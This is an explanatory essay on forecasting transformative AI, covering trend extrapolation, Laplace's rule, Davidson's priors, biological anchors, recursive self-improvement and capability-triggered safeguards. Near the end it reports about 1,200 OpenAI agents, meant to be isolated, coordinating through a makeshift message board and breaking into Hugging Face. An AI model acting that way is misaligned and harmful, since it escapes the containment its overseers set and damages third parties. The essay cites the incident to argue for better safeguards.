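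Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted later data. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same months that reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

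There are reasons to doubt that AI progress sped up at all. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the size of the steps on such an index depends on the statistical model, as it does on an IQ scale. Score increases from 50 to 73 per cent and from 73 to 88 per cent are not equal gains in mathematical ability. Developers also train models with popular tests in mind. Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons could both have started rising faster in 2024 for that reason, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

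If the improvement was real, a new method probably caused much but not all of it. Extending the earlier trend from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127 in April 2024 would have given a forecast of 154 in mid-2027, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached that score in November 2025. No one could have made this forecast at the time, because METR and Epoch AI did not publish their measures until 2025. Like Moore's law, these trends became visible only after they had run for some years.

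A forecaster in early 2024 could have known from published papers that researchers were trying to combine language models with reinforcement learning. That was a reason to consider faster progress a serious possibility, but not enough to predict when it would come or how large it would be.

### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling about every eight months since 2012. Such a regular rate suggests a steady series of small improvements, as with solar panels.

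Hans Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on that account in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important improvements from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, these improvements explained less than a tenfold gain, and other improvements described in the literature explained less than another tenfold.

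The team then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the recurrent networks it replaced grows with computing power. By extrapolating to the largest models, they could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain, most of it from the transformer. Their experiments were much smaller than those models, so the result is uncertain. If it is right, an apparently steady trend included a large contribution from one invention that no forecaster had described. The trend still continued for years after 2017 without requiring another invention as large, because the transformer became more valuable as developers built bigger models.

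### The acceleration of 2026

Forecasters who had expected too much progress in 2025 soon found they were expecting too little. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the 2025 survey, published new predictions in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by early March her forecast of METR's time horizon already seemed clearly too low. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's new model gave a date for the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved their forecasts earlier again, partly because they now thought METR's time horizon doubled every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5.

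Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal Anthropic data, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up came from researchers' use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

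Few forecasters had expected the recent acceleration in AI R&D. Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario they had graded as too fast nine months earlier. Globaia reports that three months before the update, even the most bullish of them had given such a pace less than a 4 per cent chance.

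The finding covers one company's models on tasks that are easy to check. When METR included models from other companies, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, but it may be too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. METR also warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

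Public scores show a smaller change. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the trend of 15 points a year would take that to about 169 by November 2026. The leading model then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174. Much of that gap of about five points could be noise, because Epoch AI's regular recalculations can move scores by a few points.

Outsiders cannot learn from METR's report which methods were responsible, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anyone forecasting from the public record therefore has an estimate of the pace but very little information about its causes.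 The published data fit two explanations equally well, a single jump followed by steady progress or a process in which each gain speeds up the next, and these lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

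## Does forecasting transformative AI require foreseeing a breakthrough?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project subtitled its latest update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a dramatic speed-up of AI progress caused by AI itself. Many people expect one to lead quickly to transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A sceptic can reply that nobody is in a position to give such a date:

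1. Transformative AI needs at least one innovation that nobody has yet made.
2. Nobody can foresee such an innovation.
3. Therefore nobody can forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

The first premise is almost certainly true if small improvements count, since every new model contains some. But forecasters predicted the price of solar panels despite unforeseen small improvements, so the missing innovation has to be a breakthrough to cast doubt on a forecast date for transformative AI.

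### Whether an idea is missing

Some of the people who build AI expect present methods to provide most of what transformative AI requires. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists his forecast among the best evidence that AI progress will accelerate. Clark also co-wrote a policy paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and 20 others, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It cites Anthropic's figure for the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

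The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better methods, would be needed to automate coding. That estimate assumes that whatever has lengthened the horizons so far will continue to do so.

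Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed a different design. The system would learn how the world behaves from video and other observations, predict the outcomes of possible actions in abstract terms, and use those predictions to plan.

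The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. In one experiment he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. Marcus thinks networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols.

David Deutsch made a more radical argument in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). He thinks general intelligence depends on the ability to create new explanations, and that nobody will program this ability until philosophers or scientists understand how it works. In his view, expecting it to emerge from better versions of existing programs is like expecting tall enough buildings to fly. But people have often made things work before they could explain them. GPT-3 learned to do sums without being programmed to, and nobody could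 say in detail how it did them. Evolution also produced human intelligence without a theory. Both examples count against the claim that a theory must come first, though neither shows that present methods will produce general intelligence.

Part of the disagreement is about what "present methods" means. In early 2024 a sceptic could have said that language models lacked a way to reason through long problems. Developers then used reinforcement learning to give them one, at least for problems whose answers a program can check. The sceptic can count this as the discovery of a missing idea, and an optimist as an extension of known techniques. A clearer test is whether a system can learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks, as a new employee does, without its developers retraining it.

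Nobody can settle the first premise in advance. Proving that no idea is missing would require building the system, and the fact that present methods fail at a task does not show that better versions will fail, as Rutherford's remark about atomic power illustrates. The sceptic also has to assume that a forecaster cannot estimate the date of an innovation without describing it.

### Laplace's rule

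In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what chance someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they knew only that it had risen every day so far. He assumed that each day had the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that every value of this chance was equally likely at the start. Under these assumptions, after *n* sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

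Forecasters can apply the same rule to a run of failures. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AGI is not quite the same as transformative AI, because a society might be slow to use it, or a less general system might transform society first.

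Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 they had tried for 70 years without success. By Laplace's rule, the chance of failing again is 71/72 in the next year, 72/73 in the year after, and so on up to 80/81 in the tenth year. The product of these fractions is 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12 per cent.

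To make this estimate, a forecaster needs to be able to recognise AGI and to know that nobody has built it yet, but does not need any idea of how it will work. If the estimate is any good, it is a counterexample to the sceptic's reasoning.

Davidson shows that Laplace's rule has a serious fault. It gives the first attempt at anything a 50 per cent chance of success. Somebody using it in 1956, with each year as a trial, would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Even the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, who hoped for a significant advance in one summer, did not promise AGI that soon. The early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each month counts as a trial, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99 per cent.

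After 70 years, counting in months instead of years hardly matters, but counting computing power instead of time does. Davidson starts from the computation that one dollar would buy in 1956. By his figures, the largest training run had grown nearly 18 powers of ten, or about 59 doublings, by the time of GPT-3 in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Fourfold growth adds two doublings a year, which would bring the total to about 71 by 2026.

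| What counts as a trial | Failures by 2026 | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A doubling of compute, if growth stays fourfold a year | 71 | 20 | 22% |
| A doubling of compute, if growth slows to twofold a year | 71 | 10 | 12% |
| A doubling of compute above 10²¹ operations, with fourfold growth | 20 | 20 | 49% |

The last row uses a later starting point that Davidson also considers. The first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and its developers will have to run it for a couple of weeks to find its faults. On one estimate of the brain's power, such a run would take about 10²¹ operations. If AGI was impossible below that level, earlier failures are not evidence of how hard it is, and only the 20 or so doublings since that level was reached count.

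The answers range from 12 to 49 per cent, although all four rows use Laplace's rule. With this rule, the forecaster does not have to describe the innovation, but still has to decide what drives progress towards it and when serious attempts began.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first trial from experience with other technologies. A prior is a probability assigned before considering the detailed evidence, and he calls his semi-informative because they use a little outside knowledge. If the first trial has a chance of 1 in *N*, then in his preferred version of the model the chance of success within the next *m* trials, after *n* failures, is

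*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. For one-year trials, Davidson's central choice of *N* is 300. After 70 failed years, the chance of success in the next ten is then 10/379, or 2.6 per cent. His preferred range for *N* runs from 100 to 1,000, which gives chances from 5.6 down to 0.9 per cent.

Davidson drew this range from several comparison groups. One consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 examples, and their median completion time of 75 years is evidence against a very low annual chance of AGI. Another group consists of developments that changed work and society as much as AGI might. These are rare, which is evidence against a high annual chance. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

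The estimate again depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Forecasting from 2020, he gives a central estimate for AGI by 2036 of 4 per cent if trials are years, 8 per cent if they are increases in the total work done by researchers, and 15 per cent if they are increases in computing power. The estimate based on research is higher because the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for the number of American researchers over most of a century. Combining the three approaches, and assigning an initial 10 per cent chance to AGI being impossible, he arrives at 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

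Seven decades of failure to build AGI are weak evidence that it is far away for someone who expected a long search from the start. If they put the chance of success in the first year at 1 in 300, 70 years of failure lower their estimate for the next year only to 1 in 370.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that Davidson's model treats AI research as a sequence of independent trials, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that a "first trial" has no clear meaning in research and calls the model useless. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic. He also tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances of success in these models were within a factor of two of those in his original model.

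Another commenter, replying to *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes checking whether the same prior works for other ambitious technologies in the same comparison groups, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, or highly accurate forecasts ten years ahead. A forecaster could apply the prior to a long list of such goals from the past and count how many had been achieved. Davidson's 11 examples are unsuitable for this test because they come mainly from successful projects, which creates survivorship bias.

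The model also deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the same omission could make them too low. He meant the prior as a starting point for considering the rest of the evidence, and most of that evidence has appeared since he wrote.

### The brain as a proof of possibility

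Ajeya Cotra used more specific evidence in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, her 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible. In Kuusi and Meyer's terms, she reasoned from a realised target to a promising technique, as inventors once reasoned from birds to flying machines.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. She then allowed for better methods, cheaper chips and bigger budgets, and looked for the year in which somebody could afford the training. For the first step she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Davidson gives figures for two of them:

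- *A human lifetime.* If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life, while a person is learning.
- *Evolution.* All the nervous systems in the history of animal life performed about 10⁴¹ operations, by Cotra's estimate.

Her main anchors lay between these extremes. For these, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and used the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how much training it would need.

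Exponential growth could close even the gap of 17 powers of ten. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods triple the value of each operation each year, effective computing power grows twelvefold a year and covers the gap in about 16 years. This assumes that budgets and chip supplies can keep growing at the same rate, which they may not.

Training GPT-3 took about a third of the lifetime figure, which is the low end of the range, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 20 times that figure. GPT-4 was not generally intelligent in Davidson's sense, so matching a lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods of 2023. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain and predicted that a supercomputer would match his estimate before 2010. He was right about the hardware, but no machine of 2010 had human-level intelligence.

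The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a machine built on different principles may need a very different amount of computation, so the biological figures carry little information. Cotra's method partly meets this objection by spreading probability over many powers of ten. But the forecast date then depends heavily on how she divides the probability among the anchors, and biology does not determine that division.

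In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had begun to consider a lower threshold, an AI that could automate AI research and so bring about the rest. She had also seen language models continue to improve with size, and had come to think that some abilities might not need the very expensive training she had expected. None of these reasons came from biology, which suggests that a biological anchor can supply a first estimate when there is nothing better, but that observed performance soon matters more.

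### Scenarios that assume the breakthrough

Other forecasters take the arrival of general AI as given and ask what would follow. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, did this in a study of work and technology up to 2050. More than 300 people from 45 countries answered the first survey, and over 450 then commented on draft scenarios.

*Tulevaisuuspolkuja kapeasta tekoälystä vahvaan tekoälyyn* ("Future paths from narrow AI to strong AI"; Kuusi and Heinonen, 2020) arranges the study's three scenarios by how fast general AI develops and how widely governments introduce a basic income or another livelihood that does not depend on the labour market. Kuusi and Heinonen also discuss the study in English in *Scenarios From Artificial Narrow Intelligence to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022).

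In the first scenario, general AI develops fairly slowly and basic income spreads gradually. Of the world's six billion workers in 2050, two billion have permanent jobs, two billion work for themselves, and the rest live by subsistence work or are looking for a job. In the second, general AI develops quickly while governments think they cannot afford a basic income. Only two billion people are employed or self-employed, and crime and terrorism spread. In the third, general AI also develops quickly, but basic income is widespread and people welcome their freedom from work. An early draft, the Millennium Project's *Future Work/Tech 2050 Global Scenarios* (2016), attributes the better outcome to governments having anticipated the effects of general AI and studied how to phase in a basic income.

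All three scenarios assume that general AI is in wide use by about 2050, so they provide no evidence that it will be. Kuusi and Heinonen think few of the panellists doubted it. But Di Berardo (2022), in *Analysis of Work/Tech 2050 on World Futures Review*, notes that the experts were invited, and people who think general AI impossible may be less likely to join such a study.

The scenarios are more useful as descriptions of what would happen under certain conditions. In them, how fast general AI advances matters mainly because governments need time to respond. Kuusi and Heinonen write that even the moderate first scenario would become much riskier if breakthroughs that surprised society made general AI advance quickly. A government can act on that warning without knowing what the breakthroughs would be.

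The two researchers also criticise the study for covering climate change very little and for ranking more than 90 proposed actions by the panel's average ratings. Averaging lowers the rank of controversial proposals, although one of them may prove decisive. Basic income, which the scenarios depend on, received ratings between 6.3 and 6.8 out of 10, while the top-rated education proposal received 8.4.

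### If AI systems make the innovations

The sceptic assumes that people must find the missing breakthrough. If AI systems increasingly do the research, a forecaster can estimate how fast the number and quality of researchers will grow without predicting what they will discover. Chan and colleagues take this approach. They include entirely new AI paradigms among the advances that automated researchers might make, so their argument does not require present methods to be sufficient.

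They describe a loop in which AI systems get better at AI research and then help build better successors. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it now employs. They think some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

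At least four things could slow the loop. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues summarise the effect of diminishing returns in a number *r*. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because new ideas then become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. Ho and Whitfill estimated values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half.

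Such a forecast is compatible with Popper's argument because it predicts only a rate. But the historical data on *r* come from fields where human researchers used growing amounts of computing power, and nobody has observed a field in which machines do all the research.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, set a stricter test than whether AI helps with AI research. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it has three factors:

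*return to research* × *effect of capability on research* × *effect of efficiency on capability* > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of performance. It has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, which makes the return to research about 1. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure of capability used here, by about 0.065 points. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must make research at least 1 per cent more productive. One full point must therefore make it at least about 15 per cent more productive (1 divided by 0.065).

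They then roughly estimate how much each point adds to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A rate of 15 per cent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

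By this estimate the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but the estimate is very uncertain. The reported fourfold gain is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them and because writing code is only part of research. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points have probably added more than the early ones. The threshold is uncertain too. If the return to research were between 1.2 and 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill's estimates suggest, the threshold would fall to between 13 and 8 per cent, and 8 per cent is already below the estimated gain of 9 per cent. The two teams did not define inputs in quite the same way, so this comparison shows only how easily the conclusion could change.

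Chan and colleagues likewise think that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. Other evidence supports this view. In tests of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 chose better than human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

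Neither growing use of AI nor faster progress proves that the loop sustains itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can do more of the work without each round of improvements making the next easier. METR found that Anthropic's scores have recently risen almost twice as fast as before, but companies were hiring people and buying chips throughout that time, so the data do not show what would happen if those inputs stopped growing.

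Computing power may be the tightest limit. Some improvements work only in very large training runs, as the transformer's growing advantage over older networks suggests, so automated researchers might discover good methods that nobody has enough chips to use. Building data centres also depends on politics. Opponents helped stop at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Optimising without inventing

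Even a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI might not improve the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these from narrow capabilities, which help AI to optimise AI. Agents progress quickly on tasks where a program can check the result, such as making a known training method run faster. They may be much weaker at making major breakthroughs, such as finding a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings.

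Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that step a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Further improvement to the same step can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short burst of progress a growth spurt. It would look like an explosion while it lasted, then stall until somebody improved the other step.

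This brings back the sceptic's first premise in a new form. If LeCun or Marcus is right about what is missing, AI agents might speed up everything except the discovery on which transformative AI depends. A forecaster who extended the trend during the growth spurt would then be badly wrong. But a system built to raise test scores could come across a more general way of learning, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad. Nobody yet has data on how likely that is.

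Automated research therefore weakens the sceptic's argument but does not refute it. It gives forecasters measurable causes of progress to consider alongside the record of past failures. They still have to assume that more research will find whatever is missing, and that assumption is much safer for the next improvement in efficiency than for a new principle of learning.

### Planning without a date

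The British sociologist of technology David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Leaded petrol illustrates the second half. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and by the time governments acted against it half a century later, carmakers had designed engines and refiners had built plants around it. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. The first half fits less well, since public health experts warned of lead poisoning from the start, but such warnings don't help unless people with power act on them.

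Collingridge advised planners to worry less about prediction and more about staying able to correct mistakes. They should prefer options whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix, and avoid depending on a single technology. A hospital that introduces AI diagnosis can follow this advice by keeping enough trained doctors to diagnose patients without it.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen propose another way to plan without a date. A team writes one set of scenarios about AI and another about the society or organisation that will use it, then combines each AI scenario with each social one. A finance ministry might combine the rapid automation of office work with a recession, and then with a labour shortage. The same AI would raise unemployment during the recession but ease the labour shortage. The ministry can prepare for both cases without predicting when either will happen.

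Planners can also tie commitments to measured capabilities. A company or government decides in advance to introduce a safeguard when AI systems pass a certain test, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and rewritten several times since, was an early example. It linked stricter security and deployment rules to signs of dangerous abilities. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments also prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence appears, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking.

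This removes the need to predict a date, but it still requires forecasting. Work on a safeguard that takes two years to build must start at least two years before the danger arrives, so somebody has to estimate the interval between the warning and the danger. Suppose the warning comes when AI can complete tasks that take a person eight hours, and the danger begins at tasks that take a working month. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, the interval is about two and a half years. If it doubles every four months, the interval is about a year and a half, and a safeguard begun at the warning would not be ready in time.

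A more basic objection is that evaluators cannot set a threshold or write a test for a danger that nobody has imagined. They can measure whether a system helps to design a virus because people already fear that it might. Physicians in 1890 could not have set rules for X-rays, which had not yet been discovered. Even a familiar danger can take an unfamiliar form. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A threshold for one agent's hacking skill would not by itself have covered cooperation among hundreds.

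Thresholds based on pace partly avoid this objection, because they do not depend on what AI systems discover. Governments could act when AI makes more than a certain share of research contributions, or when efficiency starts to improve much faster than before. Chan and colleagues suggest both as signs that an intelligence explosion has begun. However, AI companies hold most of the necessary data internally, and Cunningham and colleagues found none on how much they spend running AI systems for research. The tests would also have to be frequent, because if progress became ten times faster, three months between tests would contain what is now two and a half years of advances.
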